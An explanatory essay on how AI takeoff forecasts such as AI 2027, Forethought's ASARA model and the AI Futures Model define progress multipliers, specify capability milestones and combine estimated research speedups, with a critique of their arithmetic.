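# How AI takeoff models assign progress multipliers to capability milestones

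## What a progress multiplier measures and which models use one

A progress multiplier is the number of times faster artificial intelligence (AI) software improves when AI systems help with the research than it would if human researchers worked alone. A multiplier of 1 means AI does not speed up research, and a multiplier of 10 means a lab does ten years' worth of unaided work in one year. Forecasters use the number mainly to study AI takeoff, the period between AI that can do much of the work of AI research and AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research during 2027, with the multiplier rising at each stage.

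*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientists have speculated for decades about machines that can improve themselves. Leading AI companies now rely on AI systems in much of their research. A progress multiplier turns this speculation into a number that forecasters can use in calculations, but the number is useful only if it is clear what is speeding up and compared with what.

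### Compute, software and the feedback loop

AI systems improve because developers train them with more computing power (compute) and find better algorithms, data and training methods, which forecasters group together as software. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measures software progress by the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the training compute, software has become twice as efficient, and a lab with the same compute can train as if it had twice as much. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a lab with four times the compute and twice the efficiency has eight times the effective compute.

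Nobody knows the ordinary pace of software progress precisely. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and better training data may account for more of this than new algorithms do. A progress multiplier applies to this base rate, so a multiplier of eight means that software improves eight times as fast, not that it is eight times better. The simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, start from software that doubles every three months. An eightfold speedup would shorten that doubling time to about eleven days.

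The main inputs to software progress are research labour and experiment compute. Research labour is everything that researchers do themselves. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, divides it into implementing experiments (coding, running and monitoring them) and selecting experiments (having ideas, setting priorities, interpreting results). Skill at selection is known as research taste. Experiment compute is the computing power a lab uses to test ideas, separate from what it uses to train its main models.

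One of the main disputes in this field is how far extra labour can make up for limited experiment compute. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to remain a bottleneck even if cognitive labour became abundant. But they also thought abundant labour could produce many more findings from the same chips, for example through better experimental design and smaller test runs. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a lab with as much compute as today's labs but fewer employees and much less time to work in. They argue that anyone who expects that lab to make far less algorithmic progress should expect a lab with a very large number of automated researchers to make far more. This doesn't necessarily follow, because the returns to labour could be steep below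 today's staffing levels and shallow above them, but the argument still counts against the view that labour hardly matters.

Automation makes the supply of research labour depend on software. A better algorithm does not produce more human researchers, but it lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, which go on to find further improvements. Forethought simulates this loop with the supply of chips fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland also concentrate on software, because a lab can apply a new algorithm almost at once, while a new chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

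The loop may not accelerate, because improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on whether the gains from better software outweigh this growing difficulty. Forecasters express this as the returns to software research, r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of software arrives sooner than the last. In earlier work, Forethought concluded that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating after full automation, even with constant hardware. In a forecast, the multiplier gives the pace at which the loop starts, and r determines how that pace changes afterwards.

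### The definition in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing two versions of the same leading AI project, one that uses AI as normal to speed up its algorithmic research and one that isn't allowed to. Neither version may increase its compute significantly, and the clarifications in their appendix suggest a limit of around 1%. The multiplier is the number of weeks the version without AI help needs to make as much progress as the other makes in one week.

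Researchers in the unaided project can still run experiments on AI systems and use AI in a fixed role within training, such as generating synthetic data. They cannot use AI to improve the training process or to help choose and carry out experiments. The comparison covers only AI systems from after 2024, so any help from earlier systems is part of the baseline.

For the human workforce in the baseline, Kokotajlo and Lifland use the number of researchers that OpenBrain would have had if its past growth had continued and AI had automated none of the research, rather than the more obvious choice, its actual staff at the time. They treat its supply of compute in a similar way. They explain why in a footnote, using the example of a company with 1,000 researchers whose AI can do nearly all of their work. If the company dismissed 900 of them, the remaining 100 would make much slower progress without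 AI than the original 1,000 would have, so a multiplier measured against actual staff would jump even though the AI had not changed. A sudden influx of compute would have a similar effect, because AI systems can make better use of very large amounts of it than people can.

With a projected baseline, the same AI has the same multiplier wherever it runs. But the multiplier is somewhat less realistic, because a value of 25 does not mean 25 times what the people employed at the time could do. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this the least bad solution they have found and ask for others.

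They also leave diminishing returns over time out of the multiplier. It compares the pace of two projects at the same moment, with the same improvements left to discover, and doesn't measure how either pace compares with last year's. Lifland gives an extreme example in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. An AI with a multiplier of a million would make very little progress if it were working close to the limits of algorithmic efficiency, because almost nothing would remain to find. If the same AI could somehow work on today's problems, its multiplier would also be enormous, and it would transform the pace of research.

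The forecast of when AI would automate coding, published alongside AI 2027, mistakenly treated a multiplier of 2 as doubling the growth rate of software for as long as it lasted. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later acknowledged the error. The takeoff forecast avoids it by putting diminishing returns into a separate quantity, human-only time, which is how long people without AI help, and with fixed compute, would need to get from one milestone to the next. If that time is four years and the multiplier stays at 5 throughout, the step takes four-fifths of a year. Dividing one by the other is valid because both numbers refer to the same research, with the same difficulties. Kokotajlo and Lifland also give a practical reason for the separation. The obvious ways of building diminishing returns into the multiplier would make it depend heavily on arbitrary choices, such as whether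 to measure progress on a logarithmic scale.

### Four different speedups

A claim that AI makes research "three times faster" can refer to at least four quantities:

- Coding uplift is the speedup of software engineering work alone.
- The speedup of research labour covers all of a researcher's activities, including reading, planning, meetings and the interpretation of results.
- The speedup of software progress is the progress multiplier. It is normally smaller than the speedup of labour, because the supply of experiment compute has not grown along with the labour.
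- The speedup of all AI progress is smaller again, because part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which faster research does not directly enlarge.

An example from Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, shows how a large gain in coding output can produce a much smaller gain in overall AI progress. The lab's staff in this example produce eight times as much code as before, coding used to take half their time, and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model Kwa considers, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa then applies Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that software progress grows with labour to the power of 0.55 when experiment compute stays fixed, which gives a software speedup of about 1.77. If software supplies half of all AI progress and training compute grows as usual,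 AI as a whole advances about 1.4 times as fast.

Each of these conversions rests on an assumption that someone could reasonably dispute, such as the exponent of 0.55. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same rule to convert a fourfold speedup of labour into about 2.15 times the software progress. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast, with software supplying two-thirds of the total. The essay also describes exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible, which would give 1.5 and 2.6 times the software progress, respectively.

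"Speedup of labour" is ambiguous. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses it in a serial sense, where a company has a fourfold speedup if it would be equally happy to give up AI and have every employee work four times as fast at everything. A fourfold speedup could also mean having four times as many employees, but this is a much weaker benefit because many research tasks can't start until others finish. A third reading is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This tends to give a high figure, because people who have AI take on tasks they would never have done by hand.

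METR (2026) makes this last problem precise by distinguishing the speedup on old tasks, which people did before AI was available, from the speedup on new tasks, which they choose once they have it. The gain in the value of their work lies between the two. Kwa gives an example from METR, a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. AI may build such a tool twenty times faster than a person could, but without AI nobody would have thought it worth building. A coding uplift measured on tasks like these would be large but would provide little information about research.

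Careful wording does not always prevent this confusion. In a survey about a threefold acceleration of AI progress, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute defined the acceleration as faster growth in effective compute, which makes it a speedup of all AI progress. Judging by their written explanations, some forecasters still seem to have understood the question differently.

### From software progress to overall progress

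The last conversion matters most for reading the published forecasts, because surveys often ask about AI progress as a whole while the models need a figure for software. Kokotajlo and Lifland and Forethought all assume that software has recently supplied about half of progress and growing compute the other half. Count an ordinary year's progress as one unit. If software moves m times faster and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, the year brings m/2 units from software and 1/2 from compute, so that

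overall speedup = (m + 1) / 2.

A software multiplier of 25 therefore means AI as a whole advances 13 times as fast. An overall speedup of 5 requires a software multiplier of 9.

Both groups start from a small survey in which AI researchers estimated an overall speedup of about 5, and as a shortcut they double it to get a software multiplier of 10. Doubling is correct when training compute has stopped growing, because software then has to produce all of the progress. But the survey asked respondents to imagine compute growing at its recent rate, which makes the software multiplier 9. Under that condition, doubling always overshoots by 1. The error hardly matters for an overall speedup of 5 or 20, but for an overall speedup of 1.5, doubling gives a software multiplier of 3 instead of 2.

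The assumed share of progress that comes from software affects the result more than the shortcut does. If that share is two-thirds, as Redwood Research assumes, a multiplier of 25 gives an overall speedup of 17, and a multiplier of 7 gives an overall speedup of 5.

### The main models

In some takeoff models, the modeller chooses the multiplier for a milestone and enters it as an input. Others calculate the speedup from assumptions about how AI takes over research tasks. This second approach still depends on judgement, because the modeller has to estimate other numbers, such as how many tasks AI can do at a given level of ability and how much the remaining tasks slow research overall.

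Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, takes the second approach. He estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to take over a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to take over every one, using a growth economics model in which research accelerates as the automated share rises. The effect of automation appears in the model's results rather than as a multiplier attached to any milestone. With his best-guess settings, the transition takes about 12 years on human investment alone and about 5 years once AI contributes. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, builds on his approach and also works from the share of tasks automated.

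AI 2027's takeoff forecast is the clearest example of a model that uses a multiplier as an input. Kokotajlo and Lifland choose four milestones, estimate a multiplier for each and the time humans alone would need to reach it, and simulate moving from one milestone to the next with no growth in training compute. The table below lists their headline values. The last two columns translate these values, and the final one assumes that software supplies half of progress and that compute keeps growing, unlike in their simulation.

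| Milestone | Multiplier | Unaided work equal to one week with AI | Speedup of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder in AI research, but faster and in many copies | 5 | 5 weeks | 3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all of AI research | 25 | about 6 months | 13 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human researcher | 250 | about 5 years | about 125 |
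| Artificial superintelligence: far better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | about 38 years | about 1,000 |

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The 2027 in the scenario's title was the year its writers thought most likely when they published it, but their median dates were somewhat later.

Forethought's model also takes the speedup as an input, but it starts when AI has fully automated AI research. Forethought calls such AI ASARA ("AI systems for AI R&D automation"). The model draws the initial speedup at random from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, and then simulates how far and how fast software improves. This median isn't directly comparable to AI 2027's 25 because the milestones and baselines differ. ASARA is less capable than a superhuman AI researcher, since it matches the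 researchers it replaces, not the best of them. Forethought measures the speedup against the actual pace of software progress from 2020 to 2024, while AI 2027 measures it against a projected workforce at the time of the milestone.

The AI Futures Model, which the team behind AI 2027 released in December 2025, replaces their earlier forecasts and renames the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift". It treats coding and research taste as separate skills, adds experiment compute as an input and allows the supply of compute to grow. Its first major milestone is the automated coder, at which a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. In the August 2026 revision, AI Futures Project sets the coding uplift of present-day AI and the rate at which it is rising, and the model calculates the coding uplift at the automated coder milestone, which is 32 with median settings.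 This figure is not comparable with AI 2027's 5 for the superhuman coder, which measures software progress as a whole.

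## Specifying the milestone: skill, number of copies, speed and compute

How much an AI speeds up research depends on more than its skill. Suppose a lab trains an AI that writes research code as well as its best engineer. If each copy needs a tenth of the lab's chips and works at human speed, the lab can gain at most ten engineers, and running all ten leaves no chips for experiments. If each copy needs only a few chips and works thirty times as fast as a person, the same lab gains the equivalent of many thousands of engineers. A modeller assigning a multiplier to a milestone therefore has to specify what the AI can do, how many copies run at once, how fast each one works and what share of the lab's compute they use.

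### The AI 2027 milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland specify the skill, number of copies, speed and compute for the superhuman coder (SC). With 5% of its compute, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Coding tasks include setting up experiments but not deciding which experiments to run. The agents need to reach this speed only on average, so an SC can be weaker at some tasks. It must also have the same speed advantage over top coders with other specialities, so an AI with the strengths of only one person would not qualify. The number of human researchers is again the number projected without automation, so a company can't reach the milestone by dismissing staff.

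The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same requirements for a researcher's whole job, including research taste. Coding is part of that job, so every SAR is also an SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first SC will already be a SAR, because it is hard to predict which skills will be difficult for AI.

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) keeps the 30-fold speed and numbers, and only its skill is higher. They measure skill by the value of a researcher's labour on a logarithmic scale, and they place the SIAR twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median. Doubling a distance on a logarithmic scale squares the ratio, so if the best researcher's labour is worth 3 times the median researcher's, the SIAR's is worth 9 times the best researcher's and 27 times the median's. Their definition also describes the gap as two doublings wider,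 which would give 12 instead of 9, but their calculations square the ratio. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is roughly a SAR for every cognitive task, with a similar gap in skill above the best human. For ASI, they compare the AI with professionals across a whole field, not with the employees of one company.

The SC definition doesn't specify research taste, although taste affects how much an SC would help. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario, expect the first SC to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a frontier company. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central assumption is the 25th percentile. Lifland and Jurkovic also require 30 agents for each research engineer, while Kokotajlo and Lifland require 30 for each researcher. In a lab where half of the researchers are engineers, Lifland and Jurkovic's definition would require half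 as many agents.

### Definitions in the other models

Forethought starts from a looser definition of ASARA, AI that fully automates AI research, and then stipulates that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the researcher it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast as a human. Forethought does not specify what share of compute these systems use.

AI Futures Project defines the automated coder (AC) by its output. An AI is an AC if a present-day lab could replace all its human coders with the AI, running on 5% of the lab's compute, and progress as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. The AI could pass this test with many slow copies or a few fast ones.

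The same team's new definition of a SAR tests research taste. The AI must choose and interpret experiments as well as a human team whose members are all as skilled as the project's best researcher. It gets only 1% of the lab's compute to do this, because labs currently spend less human labour on selecting experiments than on coding. It must also qualify as an AC, with the AC's 5% compute budget. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The new definition has no 30-fold requirement for speed or number of copies.

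The AI Futures Model measures the SIAR's skill in standard deviations. A lab has too few researchers to include one as skilled as a SIAR, so AI Futures Project imagines an unlimited number of researchers produced by the same process as the lab's staff and ranks the AI among them. If the best real researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is 9 above it. This matches the AI 2027 definition if the value of researchers' labour follows a lognormal distribution, in which each standard deviation multiplies the value by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland made that assumption in their forecast.

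The model's general milestones concern the wider economy. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. AI Futures Project's test is whether it could automate 95% of US remote jobs, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

| Milestone | Skill | Number of AI workers | Speed of each | Compute |
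|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI 2027** | | | | |
| SC | Company's best coder, for coding only | 30 per human researcher | Finishes tasks 30 times as fast | 5% of the company's |
| SAR | Company's best researcher, for all AI research | 30 per human researcher | Finishes tasks 30 times as fast | 5% |
| SIAR | Above the best researcher by twice the gap between best and median | 30 per human researcher | Finishes tasks 30 times as fast | 5% |
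| ASI | A similar gap above the best professional, at every cognitive task | Roughly as for SAR | Roughly as for SAR | Roughly as for SAR |
| **Forethought** | | | | |
| ASARA | The researchers it replaces | 30 per human researcher | Thinks 30 times as fast | Not set |
| **AI Futures Model** | | | | |
| AC | Enough to replace all human coders | Not set | Not set | 5% of a present-day lab's |
| SAR | Research taste of the best researcher, and also an AC | Not set | Not set | 1%, plus the AC's 5% for coding |
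| SIAR | As in AI 2027, but in standard deviations | Not set | Not set | As for SAR |
| TED-AI | Top human experts, in 95% of US remote jobs | Enough to do any 10% of these jobs at once | Not set | Half of US AI compute for that 10% |
| ASI | Above the best human by twice the gap between best and median, in 95% of US remote jobs | Not set | Not set | Resources of a large technology company |

A modeller can also define a milestone by the share of research that AI has automated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does this without separating coding from research taste. Its 99% milestone could therefore correspond to either an AC or a SAR. METR does not use the model to predict what happens after that milestone.

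### From chips to workers

Whether a lab can run 30 agents for every researcher depends on how many chips it has and how many each agent needs. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate this for the SAR in 2027, when they expect OpenBrain to have about 10 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2024. They allocate 5% of these, or 500,000, to running AI researchers. Based on their guesses about the AI's size and the delays in running it, they estimate that these chips could support 200,000 copies, at 2.5 chips per copy, with each copy producing about 400 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text that is, on average, a little shorter than a word.

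They treat the 200,000 copies as equivalent to 50,000 agents that finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans. That works out to four copies per agent, which fits their definition because an agent may use several copies at once, for example by making many attempts in parallel and keeping the best. They also say that 50,000 is about 30 times the number of researchers they project for OpenBrain in 2027, which implies about 1,700 human researchers.

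The four copies per agent is probably the least well-supported number in this calculation. If each agent needed 40 copies to work at the required standard, the same chips would support only 5,000 agents, or three per researcher. The AI would have the skill of a SAR, but the company would not have reached the milestone. It could run enough agents by using half of its compute, but that would take chips away from training and experiments.

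The 5% figure reflects the share of compute that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected companies to use for automated research around the time of the SC. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), another AI 2027 supplement, gives similar shares of 4% in 2026 and 6% throughout 2027. Dean does not let the share rise further because the company would then have abundant research labour but too little compute for experiments. In the forecast, the share for experiments grows from 6% in 2026 to 35% at the end of 2027.

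Within a fixed budget, a lab has to choose between more copies and faster ones. Dean works out the two extremes for an AI with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 of the specialised chips that a leading company might have in 2027. These chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy in the second setup runs 30 times faster, but together they produce about one-fifteenth as much text. To produce each token, a chip has to read the AI's parameters from memory. Many copies can share one reading, which saves work overall, but the chip must also read what each copy is keeping track of, so adding copies slows all of them down. The 30-fold speed and 30-fold number of copies in the definitions are therefore one of many combinations a lab could choose with the same hardware.

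Dean's own projection for the third quarter of 2027, when the scenario's SAR arrives, is 500,000 copies at 360 tokens a second. Their total output is more than twice that in Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation because Dean assumes more chips and a smaller AI. Copy counts can therefore vary greatly under assumptions that both supplements present as reasonable.

### Token speed and task speed

Kokotajlo and Lifland define speed by how long tasks take, and state that an agent need not write or think 30 times as fast as a person. If the best coder needs 30 hours for a task, an SC should need about one. It could do this by thinking quickly, splitting the task among several copies or making fewer mistakes. An AI that produces text very quickly might still be slow to finish tasks because it spends most of its time on approaches that fail.

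In the supply calculation, each copy runs at 400 tokens a second, or 300 words a second at the usual rate of about three-quarters of a word per token. Dean equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, which puts a person at 10 words a second. By that measure, one copy thinks about 30 times as fast as a person. Kokotajlo and Lifland nevertheless count four copies as one agent that finishes tasks 30 times as fast, so in effect they assume that the AI needs about four times as much thinking as the best human to do the same work.

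Forethought defines ASARA by thinking speed and describes AI 2027's SAR as equally fast. That comparison is only approximately right, because an ASARA system that thinks 30 times as fast as a researcher but needs twice as much thinking per task would finish tasks only 15 times as fast.

Task speed in AI 2027 excludes the time an agent spends waiting for experiments. Suppose a task consists of 20 hours of coding and a 10-hour training run. An agent that codes 30 times as fast finishes the coding in 40 minutes, but the run still takes 10 hours, so it completes the whole task only 2.8 times as fast. If the definition counted waiting time, no coder could reach a 30-fold speedup on such a task, and reaching the milestone would depend on how quickly the lab's chips ran experiments. The modeller already accounts for waiting when estimating the multiplier, so including it in the milestone as well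 would count the same delay twice.

### How the definition changes the multiplier

Forethought points out that "full automation of AI research" could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI, or replacing them all with a million far better ones. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers. If it replaces them with 1,000 AI systems that are each 10% more productive, its research labour grows only 1.1-fold and progress would barely speed up. If the lab instead meets the definition of ASARA, with 30,000 systems thinking 30 times as fast as the researchers, its research labour grows 900-fold. Forethought's main advice is to choose one definition and keep to it.

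The 900-fold increase is a stipulation, not a forecast of what the first AI to automate research will be like. Progress would speed up by much less than 900 times, because extra researchers get in each other's way and experiment compute stays fixed. But every estimate of ASARA's multiplier starts from this increase. A modeller who instead stipulated 5 systems per researcher, each thinking 5 times as fast, would start from a 25-fold increase.

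Requiring many fast copies also delays the milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic start from an AI that can do all of the coding work at human cost and speed, and estimate how much more it has to improve before it can do that work with 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast. Lifland's median is about 7 months of progress at the 2024 rate, with an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months, and Jurkovic's median is about 6 months. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of 13.5 months. Without these requirements, the first AI to reach the milestone would give a smaller speedup.

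### Carrying a multiplier to another definition

The name "SAR" is the most likely source of mistakes because its definition has changed. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The AI 2027 scenario has a SAR in August 2027 with a multiplier of 25, but that multiplier doesn't necessarily apply to the SAR in the new forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated 25 for a workforce with 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, and the new definition requires neither. An AI that only just met the new definition would probably have a lower multiplier. How much lower depends on how many copies the lab could run, which could be far more than the definition requires.

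The coding milestones have a similar problem. AI Futures Project describes the SC as similar to the AC but somewhat stronger, so the SC's multiplier of 5 is likely to be too high for an AI that has only just become an AC. The AC's definition can't be used to derive a replacement, because it compares AI working alone with people working alone and doesn't specify how much faster coding goes when a lab has both. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use a coding uplift of 20 at the AC milestone in a simplified forecast and 32 in the full model. They expect the true figure to be a little below 32, because the full model doesn't account for labs possibly using AI for coding tasks that people do more efficiently.

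ASARA ranks below AI 2027's SAR only because it is less skilled. Both milestones involve a 30-fold increase in numbers, but Forethought expects one of the best researchers to be worth much more than 30 average ones, so the difference in skill would matter more than that increase. Forethought thinks ASARA is probably closer to the SC, which codes as well as the best humans but has weaker research taste. ASARA's median multiplier of 8 falls between AI 2027's values for the SC and the SAR, but the baselines differ, so this is only weak evidence that the estimates agree.

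Using the wrong one of these multipliers can change a forecast considerably. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the step from SAR to SIAR is 19 years of unaided human work, which would take about nine months at a constant multiplier of 25 and almost two and a half years at ASARA's 8. Replacing the multiplier alone would not correct the forecast, because the 19 years also depend on how the SAR is defined. If the definition of a SAR is weakened and the SIAR is unchanged, the SAR arrives earlier and more work remains between the two.

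Even when a milestone's definition is fixed, its multiplier applies to a particular time. Dean lists multipliers of 4 and 10 for the first two quarters of 2027, both labeled superhuman coder, and 50 for the quarter of the SAR. These are averages over three months in which the AI keeps improving, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's 5 and 25 describe AI that has just reached each milestone. Using Dean's 50 as the multiplier for a SAR would therefore double the takeoff forecast's estimate of 25.

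A modeller can still borrow an estimate by comparing the definitions part by part and removing whatever does not apply. Forethought does this with AI 2027's survey-based estimate of 26 for a SAR. It uses 21 for ASARA, which matches the part of that estimate due to extra speed and copies. This leaves out the adjustments for raising every researcher to the level of the best and for having less diverse staff. Forethought could do this only because Kokotajlo and Lifland published the separate factors as well as the total.

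## Listing the separate gains and multiplying them

Kokotajlo and Lifland get AI 2027's multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder by listing what would change in a lab once coding became very fast, guessing how much each change would speed up research, and multiplying the guesses. Anyone who disagrees with one guess can replace it and recalculate the multiplier.

They assume that a superhuman coder (SC) makes coding about 100 times as fast. This is more than the 30-fold speed in the SC's definition because the agents also outnumber the human coders and are more skilled than most of them. The 100 is a round number rather than a calculated one.

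Most of this speedup doesn't carry over to research as a whole, because labs have little idle compute. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, most of the compute goes to one large training run. Several teams share the rest, each running about one small experiment a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments. Faster coding therefore can't give the lab many more experiments of the usual kind. It has to help the lab learn more from the same compute. The four gains on the list all work this way, while a fifth factor is a loss.

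### What fast coding changes

The largest gain, a factor of 1.5 to 3, comes from flexible prioritization. Labs spread their compute over several projects even when one is clearly the most valuable. Suppose the team on the most valuable project has 20% of the compute and the lab raises its share to 100%. Today the team would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would often sit idle while the team wrote code. With an SC, the next experiment is ready soon after the last one ends, so the team could go about five times as fast.

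The lab as a whole gains less than this, because the other teams have to stop. If five teams had been sharing the compute equally, the gain would be the value of the best project divided by the average value of all five. If the projects were equally good, this ratio would be 1 and the lab would gain nothing. The range of 1.5 to 3 is therefore a guess about how unequal a lab's projects are. One researcher Forethought interviewed expected little from better allocation, because labs already put a lot of effort into it.

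Smaller experiments contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2. When compute is the main constraint, a lab that halves the compute each experiment needs can run twice as many. It can also move towards research that needs little compute, such as building scaffolds, the software that lets an AI use tools and work through long tasks. But some methods only work at large scale. One interviewee's example was training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that tested this method only on small models could wrongly abandon it.

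Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate a factor of 1.2 to 2 from wasting less compute. SCs could check each experiment for bugs before it starts, watch it as it runs and stop it once the answer is clear. At leading labs, even medium-sized experiments commonly run overnight with nobody watching. Forethought's interviewees pointed out that large experiments lose little time to bugs, because labs usually try them at a smaller scale first. One did expect a significant gain if every experiment also avoided subtler mistakes, such as testing a question that turns out to be misguided. An SC would help less with these mistakes, because avoiding them takes research taste more than coding skill.

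More elaborate experiments contribute a further factor of 1.1 to 1.5. When a team can produce a lot of code with little effort, it can test more variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations for a result.

The loss comes from a lack of diversity, which multiplies the total by 0.8 to 1. SCs are copies of one another, so they share blind spots that a colleague with a different background might notice. Kokotajlo and Lifland keep this penalty small because the SCs can ask the lab's human researchers for help.

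### Combining the estimates

The geometric midpoint of a range is the square root of its two ends multiplied together. It suits speedups because it is the same ratio away from both ends. Multiplying the midpoints of the five ranges gives

2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8.

This matches the total that Kokotajlo and Lifland report, which has a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. The total includes all five estimates, although they describe it as a combination of four. Without the loss of diversity, it would be 6.5.

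Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval is what one gets by treating the five guesses as independent, so that an overestimate of one gain tends to cancel an underestimate of another. But the errors could easily go in the same direction. For example, if useful research depends on large experiments more than they expect, several of the gains would be smaller than they guessed. The product is 1.9 if every factor is at the bottom of its range and 18 if every factor is at the top. They say their overall uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests.

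They then choose 5 instead of 5.8. They mention reasons for a higher figure: an SC could build better training environments, which would improve new AI systems directly, and it would help somewhat with selecting experiments. They also mention reasons for a lower one, including bottlenecks they have not thought of and the possibility that thinking and planning will limit progress sooner than they expect. They describe the 5 as a guess and acknowledge that the same method gives an implausibly high multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher, which is the best reason to doubt their figure for the SC.

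### The same method applied to the SAR

Kokotajlo and Lifland list seven ways a SAR would change research beyond what an SC had already achieved. Five extend factors from the earlier list, and two are improvements in research taste.

| Factor | SC | Midpoint | Further change with SAR | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5–3 | 2.12 | 1.5–3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2–2 | 1.55 | 1.5–3 | 2.12 |
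| Less waste (for the SAR, debugging experiment designs and stopping early) | 1.2–2 | 1.55 | 1.5–3 | 2.12 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1–1.5 | 1.28 | 1.1–1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8–1 | 0.89 | 0.3–1 | 0.55 |
| Better taste from having more researchers | – | – | 2–8 | 4.00 |
| Better taste from having more skilled researchers | – | – | 1.5–5 | 2.74 |
| **Product** | | **5.8** | | **74** |

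The seven new factors multiply to about 74. Multiplying this by the SC's value gives about 370 if that value is 5, or about 430 if it is 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland report 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. They rejected this as too high and chose 25, relying mainly on surveys of researchers. Even the bottom of the interval is five times the value they chose, so if 25 is roughly right, the method's estimate was much too high and its interval was far too narrow.

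### What the failure implies for the superhuman coder

One likely cause is that the gains overlap. The combined gain from reducing waste is 1.55 × 2.12, or about 3.3. If this came entirely from eliminating useless work, about 70% of today's experiment compute would have to be wasted. It is hard to believe that coding errors alone waste that much. The figure is more plausible if waste includes experiments that were never worth running, but the list already includes better choice of experiments under research taste.

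Prioritization has a similar problem. Its two midpoints multiply to 4.5, which is close to the limit in the example of five equal teams, where the gain from concentrating compute cannot exceed 5 even if four projects are worthless. More teams would raise the limit, but a SAR would still have to find very large differences in value between projects after an SC had already let the lab focus on the best ones.

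The SC list contains overlaps too. Suppose an experiment's result is clear halfway through. Stopping it at that point halves the compute it uses, and so does designing it to be half as long. Multiplying the two savings gives four times as many experiments, but the lab could run only twice as many, because both changes remove the same half.

A forecaster who multiplies separate gains also misses bottlenecks that appear only after research has sped up. If a team produces one result a week and needs a day to interpret it, it has time to spare. At five results a week, interpretation fills every working day, and a sixth result has to wait. A forecaster who considered the gains from fast coding one at a time wouldn't see this limit. A SAR removes this bottleneck by interpreting results itself, but experiment compute remains limited. In an illustration from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks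 Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, progress levels off at about 32 times its starting pace as labour grows and compute stays fixed. That ceiling follows from the settings chosen for the illustration, but it shows how gains that are each reasonable could multiply to a total that the available compute doesn't allow.

How much the SC's multiplier should be reduced depends on the source of the error. The two taste factors multiply to about 11, and without them the method would give the SAR a multiplier of between 34 and 39. If they are the main source of the error, the SC estimate may be sound, because it doesn't include them. But the method may exaggerate everything to a similar degree. Reducing the SAR's multiplier from 417 to 25 means multiplying its logarithm by about 0.53, and the same adjustment would reduce the SC's from 5.8 to about 2.6.

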